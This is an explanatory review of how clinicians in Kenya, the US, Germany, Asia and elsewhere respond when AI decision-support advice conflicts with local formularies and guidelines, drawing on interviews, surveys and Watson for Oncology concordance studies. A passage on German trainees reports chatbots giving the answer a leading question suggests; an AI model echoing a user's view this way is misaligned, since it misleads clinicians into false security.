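# How clinicians respond when AI advice conflicts with local formularies and guidelines

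## AI advice, local formularies and local guidelines

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. Older systems work from fixed rules, such as an alert when two medicines on a prescription interact. Newer ones send the patient's notes to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and show the clinician its written answer. Both sorts sometimes recommend a medicine that the clinic cannot supply, or a treatment that the country's guideline does not support. The clinician must then decide how to treat the patient and how much to rely on the software next time.

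Much of the direct evidence on those decisions comes from Penda Health, a private company with 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, non-physicians licensed to diagnose and prescribe independently. Penda has built two language-model tools. AI Consult 1, introduced in 2024, gave advice when a clinician pressed a button. AI Consult 2, from 2025, checks every visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal.

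### Who decides what a clinic can prescribe

A formulary is the list of medicines that a hospital, clinic network, insurer or country stocks, pays for or approves for use. In a hospital or an insurance plan, a committee of clinicians and managers usually draws up the list, weighing each medicine's benefits against its cost.

An essential medicines list serves a similar purpose for a whole country. In its *Model List of Essential Medicines*, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) defines essential medicines as those that meet a population's priority health needs, chosen for public health relevance, evidence of efficacy and safety, and cost-effectiveness compared with the alternatives. WHO published the first list in 1977 and revises it every two years. The model list is not binding, and countries adopt it or adapt it to their own priorities.

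Kenya relied heavily on local judgement when it adapted its list of essential medicines. The Ministry of Health's *Kenya Essential Medicines List 2023* includes 696 medicines. A national committee oversees the list, and the ministry encourages counties and facilities to form their own committees. The reviewers used thirteen criteria. Some are medical, such as safety and efficacy. Others could lead to different choices in another country: the total cost of treatment, registration with the national regulator, local manufacture, the staff and equipment the medicine requires, and whether paying for it would take money from medicines that more patients need.

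The list also gives the lowest level of the health system at which each medicine should be available, from community health services (level 1) to tertiary hospitals (level 6). Ibuprofen starts at level 2, the dispensary. Celecoxib, another anti-inflammatory painkiller, starts at level 4, the primary hospital, so a level 3 health centre would not be expected to stock it. WHO sorts antibiotics into Access (first choices for common infections), Watch (more likely to promote resistance) and Reserve (last resorts). Because resistance varies from place to place, WHO asks each country to make its own classification from local data.

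The Kenyan list may include a medicine that nobody yet sells in Kenya, if the reviewers think it essential and want a supply arranged. The list does not rank medicines by preference; the local guideline does. A local guideline is the set of treatment instructions in force where the clinician works, whether the state or the institution issued them. An example is Kenya's *Basic Paediatric Protocols* (2022), which the Ministry of Health issues for the care of children up to five. Such a guideline typically gives the first treatment to try, the dose, and when to refer the patient.

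Guidelines differ even between wealthy countries. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput et al., 2026) describes a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 4.5%. US guidelines recommend a statin for nearly everyone with diabetes between 40 and 75, while UK guidance recommends routinely offering one only when the ten-year risk is at least 10%. Statins are readily available in both countries, but their guideline committees chose different criteria for prescribing them.

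Lists and guidelines also change. Kenya's 2023 list added 179 medicines to the 2019 edition and dropped 68. Bhutan's Ministry of Health replaced the anticoagulant dabigatran with apixaban in its *National Essential Medicines List 2023* (2023), citing better efficacy and less bleeding.

### The kinds of local conflict

A local conflict occurs when AI advice does not match the formulary, the local guideline or the tests available on site. Five kinds recur, and they put the clinician in different positions.

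- The medicine is not sold in the country. A Penda clinician whom Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, interviewed said that AI Consult 1 sometimes recommended medicines unavailable in Kenya.
- The country has the medicine but the clinic does not stock it, as when the advice is celecoxib and the patient is in a level 3 health centre.
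- The clinic stocks the medicine but the guideline puts another first. The model suggests azithromycin, a Watch antibiotic, for a child with uncomplicated pneumonia, and the guideline starts with amoxicillin, an Access one.
- The treatment is right but the dose or fluid regimen differs. Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that the tool's advice on fluids for dehydration departed slightly from the Kenyan protocol.
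- The advice depends on a test that the clinic does not perform. The same clinician who mentioned unavailable medicines also mentioned tests uncommon at that level of facility.

In the fluid example, "slightly different" rules can produce very different volumes. The Global Task Force on Cholera Control's *Treatment for Severe dehydration* (2024) prescribes 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram in the first 30 minutes for anyone over a year old, then 70 mL per kilogram over two and a half hours. For a child of 19 kg, that is 570 mL followed by 1,330 mL. A prescribing exercise from the University of Leeds starts a child of the same weight on a bolus of 10 mL per kilogram, or 190 mL, in under ten minutes, with the remaining fluids calculated afterwards. The two rules are for partly different emergencies, the first for severe dehydration and the second for shock. A model has to identify from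 a short note which emergency it faces and which country's rule applies.

In the first two kinds of conflict, and usually in the last, the clinician cannot follow the advice immediately, even if they agree with it. They can follow it when the conflict is over the first choice or the dose, so they have to decide whether to do so.

### Why language models give such advice

Models learn mostly from text produced in rich countries. *Alignment Debt* (2025) says most commercial language models are trained mainly on English and Western web text, and *Africa-Papers* (2026) puts African scholarship at under 0.5% of the academic text used in training. Models can also misidentify local brands. One Penda clinician reported that the tool could mistake Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic.

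Bergamaschi and colleagues measured the effect of this imbalance. They wrote 731 pairs of patient cases around points where the US and International editions of a clinical reference work disagree, then had seven of Google's lighter Gemini models propose treatment. Although the prompt named the region, the models followed the matching edition an average of 11.1 percentage points more often for the US version of a case than for the International one. Some answers used British vocabulary and the British emergency number but still applied American thresholds. Both editions mainly reflect high-income health systems, so the gap could well be wider for a Kenyan or Ugandan clinic. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurologists reviewing a model's reasoning about Ugandan children traced its errors to Western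 prescribing habits, which hints at such a gap.

The usual tests of medical AI do little to show whether its advice fits local formularies and guidelines. *RxEval* (2026), a benchmark for medication advice, draws its cases from one US hospital and warns that some of the medicines may be unavailable elsewhere. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a case from India in which graders using a standard benchmark marked a chatbot's dietary advice as wrong because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States. Developers who tune a model to score well on such tests are in effect tuning it towards American practice.

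The advice also depends on the information the model receives with each request. AI Consult 1 sent the model the patient's age and sex, vital signs, notes, test results, diagnosis and medication orders. Penda wrote prompts intended to fit the advice to the local context, but the system did not look up Kenyan guidelines, and Obong'o and colleagues list no stock data among its inputs. Without stock data, the model's advice cannot reliably match the drugs available. The model may also have to infer the country. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, used the language of the question to infer the patient's location and changed its emergency advice accordingly. The paper sensibly recommends stating the country, but its evidence comes from telling the model that the patient was in the United States, the country whose norms the model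 is most likely to have learned. The gap that Bergamaschi and colleagues found even with the region stated suggests that naming the country will not be enough elsewhere.

Models also reproduce guidelines that have been replaced. In 2025 US cardiologists lowered the ten-year cardiovascular risk at which a person with mildly raised blood pressure should start medication, from 10% to 7.5%. A 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4%, who would previously have received only lifestyle advice, should therefore now receive a drug as well. Across 630 cases built on recent revisions like this one, the Gemini models gave the up-to-date answer 70.9% of the time, and Bergamaschi and colleagues note that they often used the superseded rule instead. Far more has been written about a rule that was in force for years than about its recent replacement. Clinicians also cannot safely check the advice by asking the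 model which guideline it came from. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the source guideline, and no model gave the right title more than 60% of the time for any country, region or international body.

The local document can also be the outdated one. Kenya's health ministry intends to revise its medicines list at least every two years, but the 2019 and 2023 editions are four years apart. A model trained on the newest international evidence will contradict a local document that has not been updated to reflect it.

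### Conflict is not the same as harm

Harmful advice here means advice that reviewers judge could injure the patient if followed. Whether advice is harmful is a separate question from whether it conflicts with a local formulary or guideline. Some advice has both problems, some has only one, and some has neither.

| | Not harmful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits the formulary and guideline** | Intravenous fluid at the guideline's rate for a severely dehydrated, well-nourished child | The guideline's first-choice penicillin, for a patient whose notes omit a penicillin allergy |
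| **Conflicts with them** | A blood-pressure drug for the man with a risk of 8.4%, in a clinic whose guideline still waits for 10% | Fluid at 30 mL/kg in 30 minutes for a severely malnourished child in shock, where the guideline allows 15 mL/kg over an hour |

The bottom right cell is the case people tend to mean when they worry about foreign advice. The lower rate comes from a WHO chart, *How to give intravenous fluids to a child in shock with severe malnutrition*. Departing from the local guideline here is dangerous because the lower rate protects a malnourished child's heart, which may not cope with a fast infusion.

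In the bottom left cell, the advice breaks the local guideline but, if the newer evidence is right, serves the patient better. Before Bhutan revised its formulary in 2023, for example, advice to use apixaban after a hip replacement would have conflicted with the formulary, which listed dabigatran. The ministry's reasons for the switch imply that the advice would have been good. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) argues more generally that guidelines do not describe the best treatment for each individual, because they set generic professional standards, simplify so that people can use them, and change slowly. Rajesh and colleagues add that what local doctors prescribe partly reflects what was affordable or in stock. None of this justifies ignoring the guideline whenever a model disagrees with it, because a better drug doesn't help a patient who cannot buy it, and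 a delay spent looking for it can cause harm.

The top right cell matters most because nothing in the advice looks out of place locally. It may also contain most of the harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 answers from AI Consult 1. Of these, 1,455 fitted local guidelines and 115 contained harmful advice, so at least 101 of the harmful answers fitted the guidelines. The 1,455 include answers that only "mostly" fitted, and in some of those the harmful sentence may have been the part that did not fit. Even so, a clinician who watched only for local conflicts would probably have missed much of the harmful advice.

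### Trust, reliance and the two follow rates

Trust is a clinician's belief or feeling that the advice can be relied on, and researchers usually measure it by asking clinicians. Reliance is what the clinician does with the advice, measured by whether the decision follows it. A clinician can have one without the other. For example, a clinician who trusts the software completely will still not prescribe a drug the pharmacy does not have, and one who distrusts it may follow its advice at the end of a long shift because checking takes time.

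Trust is calibrated when it matches the quality of the advice, so that the clinician follows good advice and rejects bad. Over-reliance is following advice that should be rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that should be followed. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Clinicians can also calibrate their trust within a single answer, accepting one part and rejecting another. In a separate part of their study, Bergamaschi and colleagues showed AI recommendations to nine primary care physicians. In a case of suspected thyroid failure, the model recommended starting hormone treatment before a confirmatory test. The physician rejected the prescription but accepted the test.

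Local conflicts affect how well clinicians calibrate their trust in AI advice because clinicians can see these errors. Anyone in the clinic knows which drugs are in stock, but far fewer people can tell whether an unfamiliar diagnosis is right. It is natural for clinicians to judge the software's diagnoses by how well its advice fits local conditions. This is wise only if advice that conflicts with local conditions is also more likely to cause harm, and the table gives reason to doubt that it is.

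To tell whether a clinician's trust in AI advice is calibrated, we need two follow rates, one for helpful advice and one for harmful advice. Each rate is the share of that kind of advice that appears in the clinician's final decisions. Suppose a model advises on ten cases, with helpful advice in eight and harmful advice in two, and three clinicians see all ten.

| | Helpful advice followed (of 8) | Harmful advice followed (of 2) | All advice followed (of 10) |
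|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 6 (75%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (60%) |
| Clinician B | 4 (50%) | 2 (100%) | 6 (60%) |
| Clinician C | 4 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 5 (50%) |

A and B accepted AI advice at the same overall rate, so that figure alone cannot distinguish them. A rejected both harmful recommendations but also rejected two helpful ones. B accepted both harmful recommendations and rejected half of the helpful ones, and so both over-relied and under-relied on the AI.

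Clinician C used to follow all ten recommendations, but lost confidence after a run of recommendations for unavailable medicines and now follows about half. As a result, C has avoided one piece of harmful advice and missed four pieces of helpful advice. C's rates of following helpful and harmful advice have both fallen from 100% to 50%, so C is more sceptical but no better at telling good advice from bad. If only the rate for harmful advice had fallen, the loss of confidence would have improved C's calibration.

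Anyone who computes these rates must also decide whether advice counts as followed when it only repeats what the clinician had already chosen to do. Suppose B had written both harmful prescriptions before opening the software, and the model then endorsed them. The final record would still contain the harmful advice and the rate would still be 100%, though the software had changed nothing. Agweyu and colleagues reported the best-known figures in this field, 58% for harmful advice and 22% for beneficial advice, from Penda's clinics. Those figures may partly reflect how they handled this question.

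## What clinicians say in interviews and surveys

Clinicians at Penda used AI Consult 1 more and more during 2024, even though some complained that its advice did not fit Kenya. Obong'o and colleagues found this in a study of the tool's first eight months, from 1 February to 1 October. They analysed system logs from all 16 clinics and held interviews and group discussions with 42 staff from eight of them: 26 clinical officers, ten clinic managers, four nurses, a quality assurance manager and a business analyst. The eight included busy and quiet clinics, and clinics where staff used the tool often or rarely. The interviewers were independent of Penda, which should have made it easier for staff to criticise the tool, although some of the paper's co-authors were Penda employees.

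### Use and confidence at Penda Health

The clinics recorded 258,106 visits in those eight months, and clinicians opened AI Consult 1 in 56,050 of them (21.7%). Use rose from 4% of visits at the start to 47% at the end.

Clinicians chose what to ask for each time they opened the tool. Of 75,519 requests, 61% were for a short summary of feedback on the case, 15% for a longer review, and 23% for a management plan, meaning treatment guidance for the diagnosis entered. One would expect most local conflicts to appear in the management plans. Visits with only a management plan fell from 37% of visits with AI advice in April to 15% in September, though their number rose from 1,164 to 3,052. The short summaries, which grew fastest, could also contain treatment advice, so the falling share may not mean that clinicians were learning to avoid the tool's treatment advice.

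Clinicians could also give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, with only about 120 thumbs down. In the review by Agweyu and colleagues, about 8% of the tool's answers contained harmful advice. That review covered a different set of answers, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that clinicians gave a thumbs up when they found an answer useful, without necessarily checking it for errors. We also don't know what they thought of the 69% they left unrated.

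The interviews were also positive, though less overwhelmingly. Twenty-five interviewees valued the tool's responses, and 14 said the responses were accurate most of the time. Thirteen said it prompted them to take steps they might have overlooked, such as following up an abnormal vital sign. Seven recalled being sceptical or afraid at first, partly because they thought the tool might replace them. Their confidence grew with training, support from colleagues and improvements that made the tool easier to use.

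Along with this praise, clinicians complained about how well the tool fit local practice. The clinician who mentioned medicines unavailable in Kenya first said that the suggestions were generally accurate. The one who raised the fluids for dehydration also mentioned diabetes medicines, and said that such departures from the Kenyan protocol could worry clinicians who knew the local guidelines. Four people reported that the tool had misidentified medicines, such as the cough syrup it mistook for an antibiotic. Clinicians blamed such errors partly on the tool's lack of information about local antibiotic resistance. They asked for the tool to follow the Ministry of Health's protocols more closely, which they said would let them use it with more confidence.

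Obong'o and colleagues conclude that the mismatch with local protocols created some barriers to adoption. Yet use rose almost twelvefold during a period when the mismatch persisted, because Penda's only change to the tool was to add a request for feedback on clinical notes. The paper does not report how many clinicians noticed a conflict with local protocols, or how many lost confidence because of one.

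The most likely explanation is that these errors were easy to work around. A clinician who knows the pharmacy doesn't stock a recommended drug can ignore that recommendation and use the rest of the answer. Training and encouragement from colleagues may also have outweighed the occasional bad recommendation. Some clinicians may have stopped using the tool while others adopted it, but the researchers could not check this because their extract of the logs included the clinic and date of each visit but not the clinician.

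Clinicians told the researchers that they read the tool's recommendations and then used their own knowledge to decide whether to act on them. How often they followed the recommendations has to be measured from patient records, which Agweyu and colleagues examined. Some clinicians did not open the tool when a case looked familiar, and Penda designed AI Consult 2 to close that gap.

### Intensive care: when doctors want advice and when they want agreement

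Intensive-care doctors have been more openly hostile to advice that departs from a guideline. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) provides an early example. In the study, 24 clinicians at a US academic hospital system treated simulated versions of real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A research model called the AI Clinician recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each clinician thought aloud through four cases, one without the AI and three with it. The researchers chose cases in which the model's recommendation differed from what clinicians had usually done.

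The participants fell into four groups:

- Seven ignored the model in every decision.
- Twelve negotiated with it. They might accept the fluid but refuse the vasopressor, change the dose, or put off one treatment until they had seen how the other worked.
- Three either accepted a recommendation whole or rejected it whole.
- Two accepted at least part of the recommendation every time.

Overall, clinicians who saw the recommendation made exactly the same choice as the model 42% of the time, compared with 33% for those who did not see it, so the advice seems to have brought few additional decisions into full agreement with the model. The large number of negotiators also makes follow rates hard to measure. A doctor who gives the recommended fluid now and the vasopressor two hours later could be counted as either following or rejecting the advice.

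Eight participants said they expected the AI to follow the sepsis guidelines, which start with fluids and add a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. One experienced doctor spoke of "rapidly losing faith" in the system after it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low. This is among the most direct evidence we have of a clinician losing confidence over a guideline conflict. It is unclear whether the doctor was right to lose confidence, because some evidence favours giving vasopressors earlier than the guidelines do, and nobody could say which treatment would have been better for that patient.

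Five participants judged the model by whether it agreed with what they themselves would do, and some of them were proud of departing from their colleagues' habits. Sivaraman and colleagues also noticed that even the negotiators brought a fairly fixed level of trust or scepticism to the model's advice and rarely adjusted it for the type of patient, as calibrated trust would require.

Three years later, a group including some of the same researchers observed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud through sepsis cases (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*). For decisions that a guideline or hospital protocol largely settles, such as starting antibiotics when they first suspect sepsis, the doctors wanted the AI only to confirm what they were doing. They were more open to new information, particularly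 figures on what had happened to similar patients, for decisions left to their judgement, such as how much more fluid to give or which treatment to withdraw first.

This division of labour is reasonable, but an AI that only confirms the guideline will never show a doctor that the guideline is out of date. It may be most useful to people who do not yet know the guideline well, a use that one of the observed clinicians proposed. Doctors also depart from protocols for good reasons. A clinician in a neurological unit explained that protecting the brain can matter more than meeting the sepsis protocol's blood-pressure target, so an AI that enforced the protocol would sometimes be wrong there.

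### An AI that had learned local habits

A German project shows that advice can match local practice and still conflict with good guidelines. In *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, Düvel, Lampe and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 intensive-care doctors from three hospital centres, then held a focus group at each centre. In the interviews, every doctor saw the same five patients. For each patient, the AI recommended an initial antibiotic, and then a treatment for two or three days later, when the laboratory results were in. The number of doctors who agreed with the recommendations varied widely.

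| Patient | Agreed with the first recommendation | Agreed with the recommendation after laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| 2 | 11 of 18 | 1 of 19 |
| 3 | 3 of 19 | 2 of 18 |
| 4 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| 5 | 13 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

These doctors accepted some recommendations and rejected others. For patient 2, most accepted the first recommendation and nearly all rejected the second. However, the researchers had told them that the system was a pilot and probably unreliable, which would have made them more cautious. A doctor using a finished product that the hospital has bought and endorsed may well be less critical. The paper also does not report which recommendations were correct, so the table shows how often the doctors agreed with the system, but not whether they were right to.

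The AI often recommended piperacillin/tazobactam because it was by far the most common treatment in the training data, which came from one of the participating hospitals. This combination kills a very wide range of bacteria, and guidelines try to limit such broad treatment because it encourages resistance. One doctor called piperacillin/tazobactam "an absolute no-go" for a bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*, and expected such a recommendation to count as malpractice within a few years. Training a model on local records can therefore make its advice more familiar without making it fit the guideline. Most of the doctors wanted the developers to build the antibiotic guidelines into the model.

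Younger doctors tended to agree with the AI's recommendations, although these were often poor. Doctors also worried that they would have to write a justification whenever they departed from the AI's advice. If a hospital did require this, it could encourage over-reliance, because following bad advice would take less work than rejecting it.

### The local guideline as a reason to believe

If advisers lose credibility by contradicting a guideline, citing the guideline should help them, and there is some evidence that it does for human advisers. Wong, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *Hospital Pharmacists and Antimicrobial Stewardship*, held focus groups with 74 pharmacists at three Singapore hospitals. Some pharmacists found that doctors were more receptive to antibiotic advice based on the hospital's own guideline, which infectious-disease physicians had approved. Doctors also accepted recommendations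 from those physicians that they ignored from ordinary pharmacists.

The doctors may have been responding to the standing of whoever backed the advice as much as to its content. The evidence for this is the pharmacists' impressions of the doctors, and compliance with the guideline varied between departments. A hospital guideline would plausibly give software some of the same authority, but this study did not test that.

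Clinicians may want advice that fits their local formulary as well as national guidelines. Morton, Santillo and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care*, interviewed 23 UK clinicians in 2020 and 2021 about a tool for asthma reviews. Specialists had written its rules by hand, taking account of national guidelines. The tool might, for example, advise starting a low-dose steroid inhaler without naming a product. One general practitioner said it would be "amazing" if the tool could use the local formulary and the patient's current medicines to specify exactly what to prescribe.

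The asthma interviews also show that clinicians can distrust advice even when it doesn't conflict with local guidance. The early recommendations were brief and came without reasons. One nurse dismissed a recommendation as generic advice that ignored the patient's breath test. The tool had used the test result, but the nurse couldn't see that.

Clinicians also use guidelines to check an AI's answers. Between March and June 2026, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 German doctors training in general practice (*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, 2026). Eight used AI daily, mostly ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service. Twelve said they compared AI answers with guidelines or other standard sources when something looked contradictory. Six questioned the chatbot further, and four discarded its answer if the contradiction persisted.

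This habit of checking should catch many local conflicts. It is a weaker defence against harmful advice, because most of the harmful advice at Penda broadly fitted the local guidelines. Clinicians also have to suspect a problem before they check, and one trainee pointed out that noticing a wrong answer takes a certain amount of knowledge. Three acknowledged that AI answers had strongly influenced them, or nearly had, and seven thought general practitioners were especially exposed because they often work without a colleague to ask.

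The trainees' experience also casts some doubt on the intensive-care doctors' wish for an AI that confirms their decisions. Nine of the 17 trainees used AI to check a view they had already formed, and nine described a risk of false security. Doctors feel surer when a chatbot repeats their own idea, but the idea may be no more likely to be right. One trainee observed that leading questions make this worse because the chatbot tends to give the answer the question suggests.

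### What surveys add

Surveys reach more clinicians, but their main results can seem to conflict. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 82.1% of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia said they trusted AI recommendations, and about half of all respondents said they trusted them strongly. In epocrates' *Survey* (2026), 82% of 519 clinicians named lack of trust as a problem. The two groups may not have disagreed much, because a doctor can generally trust AI recommendations and still regard trust as a problem for the technology. Even among the Saudi physicians, 63.7% thought that AI would always need human oversight.

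The epocrates figures deserve some caution because the company sells a medical reference app and surveyed clinicians for its own publication. As in the Penda study, though, doubts did not stop people from using AI. About seven in ten respondents used it at work, and users were more likely than respondents overall to name lack of trust as a problem (89% against 82%). Clinicians most often raised concerns about accuracy, liability and lack of transparency. Concerns about accuracy could include both advice that conflicts with local formularies or guidelines and invented references, but the published percentages do not separate them.

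*Triadic relations in healthcare* reports that 31.7% of physicians at a children's hospital in Boston had no concern about generative AI in patient care, 30.6% were worried and 37.7% were neutral. Figures for AI use can be misleading because much of that use has nothing to do with choosing a treatment. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* reports that all 25 cancer specialists who answered a 2026 survey in Luxembourg had used language models, but only five had used them to support clinical decisions.

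Less experienced doctors may trust AI advice more. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, 67 health professionals assessed ChatGPT's advice on lymphedema, a chronic swelling caused by poor lymph drainage. Resident doctors gave it an average trust score of 6.5, and board-certified doctors gave it 5.4. This is consistent with the German antibiotic study. But in the 2023 sepsis study, the two clinicians who accepted part of every recommendation were both senior physicians, so a hospital could not safely assume that only junior doctors need monitoring.

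None of these surveys links each respondent's trust to their decisions, so they cannot show whether doctors who lose confidence reject harmful advice in particular or more advice of every kind. The think-aloud studies recorded both trust and decisions, but only for a few cases per doctor and without an agreed right answer.

People may also be unaware of what influenced them. In Sivaraman and colleagues' 2026 sepsis study, doctors often agreed with the AI and then denied that it had affected their decision. Yet for one patient, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) appeared in every version of the AI display. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine of them did. Only one of the six doctors who treated the same patient without AI considered it.

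## Records from earlier systems: Watson for Oncology and formulary alerts

Hospital records cover far more cases than think-aloud studies, and the records from two older kinds of software are detailed enough to show why clinicians departed from the software's advice. Watson for Oncology, a cancer treatment adviser built in the United States, often recommended treatments that did not fit the countries that bought it. Formulary alerts instead support local rules by warning doctors who order a drug that is not on the hospital's own list.

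### Watson for Oncology outside the United States

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a New York hospital whose specialists supplied test cases and checked its content. A doctor or nurse entered the patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (amber) and "not recommended" (red). It reached China in March 2017. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2018 more than 70 Chinese institutions had used it for over 10,000 patients. IBM later dropped the product, and in 2022 it sold most of its Watson Health business to an investment firm, Francisco Partners.

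Hospitals abroad usually tested Watson by measuring concordance, the share of patients for whom the doctors' treatment matched one that Watson offered. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports rates in India of 93% for breast cancer, 96.4% for lung, 92.7% for rectal and 81.0% for colon. Rates in China and South Korea were often lower, and several studies there identified why doctors and Watson disagreed.

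When doctors departed from Watson's advice, they most often had a local treatment that Watson did not offer or did not put first. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared Watson's advice with the treatment of 165 patients with advanced lung cancer in Beijing. Eighteen had received icotinib and ten nedaplatin, which China's regulator had approved and Chinese guidelines supported. Watson left out both drugs because the US regulator had not approved them.

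The same problem arose with S-1, a chemotherapy capsule routinely used for stomach cancer in China and South Korea but not in the United States. In Qingdao, 55 patients were taking S-1 with oxaliplatin, a combination missing from Watson's options (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*). At a hospital in Incheon, South Korea, doctors chose S-1 alone for 19 patients after surgery, while Watson recommended other chemotherapy, in most cases combined with radiotherapy (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019, *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*).

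| Study | Patients | Agreement | Disagreements over local treatments | Agreement if Watson had offered them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, South Korea | 65, stomach | 41.5% (green only) | 19 of 38 | not calculated |
| Tian and colleagues, China | 235, stomach | 54.5% | 55 of 107 | 77.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, China | 149, lung | 65.8% | 41 of 51 | 93.2% |
| Yao and colleagues, China | 165, lung | 73.3% | 28 of 44 | 90.3% |

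The last column assumes that the local treatment was as good as Watson's, which is doubtful for the lung cancer patients whom Liu and colleagues studied in Changsha. Only seven of those 41 disagreements concerned Chinese drugs. In the other 34, Watson recommended chemotherapy and radiotherapy at the same time, and the doctors gave one after the other. Liu and colleagues wrote that Chinese patients are often too frail to tolerate both at once, but did not test this. Watson labeled most of these local treatments red, meaning that they were contraindicated or that there was strong evidence against them, so some of the patients might have done better on its advice. For others, its advice would have been dangerous. One patient also had active tuberculosis, which the standard treatment could have spread, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first.

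Insurance accounts for fewer of the recorded disagreements. In Incheon, three of the 38 arose because the patient refused a drug that the national insurer did not cover. That may be an undercount, since Choi and colleagues name several other regimens that Watson recommended and the insurer would not pay for. Their breakdown also conflicts with another table in the paper. It assigns 11 disagreements to patients whose tumours carried the HER2 protein, but the other table counts only five such patients among the disagreements.

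Liang, Li and colleagues reviewed 11 Chinese studies of Watson in *Reasons for discordance in treatment approaches*. Of the nine studies that gave reasons for disagreement, seven mentioned formulary restrictions, three mentioned differences in treatment protocol, and two mentioned preferences or cost. These are counts of studies, so a reason counts the same whether it applied to one patient or fifty.

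### What agreement with Watson can show

A concordance rate depends heavily on what the researchers count as a match. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) covered 69 patients at the Incheon hospital. The doctors' choice was among Watson's green options for 46.4% of patients, or 87.0% when amber options were included. In the Beijing study, only five of the 165 patients had received a treatment that Watson marked green, so nearly all of the 73.3% agreement came from amber options. The researchers had run a 2019 version of Watson on patients treated between 2014 and 2018, when China had not yet approved many of the newer drugs that Watson put first.

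Different treatments can also both be acceptable. Kim and colleagues checked the doctors' choices and Watson's against the same American cancer guidelines, which often allow several regimens. The doctors' choices fitted the guidelines in 97.1% of cases and Watson's in 88.4%, although the two matched at the green level less than half the time. Sometimes the doctors agreed with Watson's recommendation but could not follow it. For advanced rectal cancer, they also favoured the drug Watson recommended, regorafenib, but some patients received older chemotherapy because regorafenib was expensive and the state did not cover it.

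Finding out whether Watson or the clinicians were right requires a blind comparison. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) reports one from a private hospital in Bangkok. The researchers paired each patient's actual treatment with a green option from Watson and set aside the identical pairs. Cancer specialists from the hospital then judged the remaining pairs without knowing which treatment was Watson's.

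| Cancer | Pairs | Identical | Different, both acceptable | Only Watson's unacceptable | Only the hospital's unacceptable | Both unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 126 | 44 | 31 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Colon | 70 | 54 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Lung | 88 | 48 | 12 | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Rectal | 29 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 313 | 166 | 53 | 47 | 19 | 28 |

Watson's option differed from the hospital's in 147 pairs. The specialists rejected Watson's option more often, in 75 pairs, but they also rejected their own colleagues' choice in 47, about a third. They considered Watson's chemotherapy too toxic for one 75-year-old with lung cancer. The hospital had given a 70-year-old with more advanced lung cancer only palliative radiation, and the specialists thought the patient should have had chemotherapy, as Watson advised.

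Treatments counted as "acceptable" if they complied with the hospital's own practice, a definition that probably favoured the hospital. In 2019 the specialists judged treatments chosen in 2017 and 2018, some of which had since gone out of date. IBM paid for the study. The researchers left out any Watson option that was unavailable in Thailand, so the table does not show how often Watson recommended unavailable drugs.

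The survival data from Tian and colleagues are weak evidence that Watson was right. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's lived 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the stage of the cancer. But just over half of the unmatched patients took S-1 with oxaliplatin, which the paper describes as similarly safe and effective, so the choice of drugs is unlikely to explain such a large gap. More probably, patients with complicated disease received less standard treatment and also died sooner.

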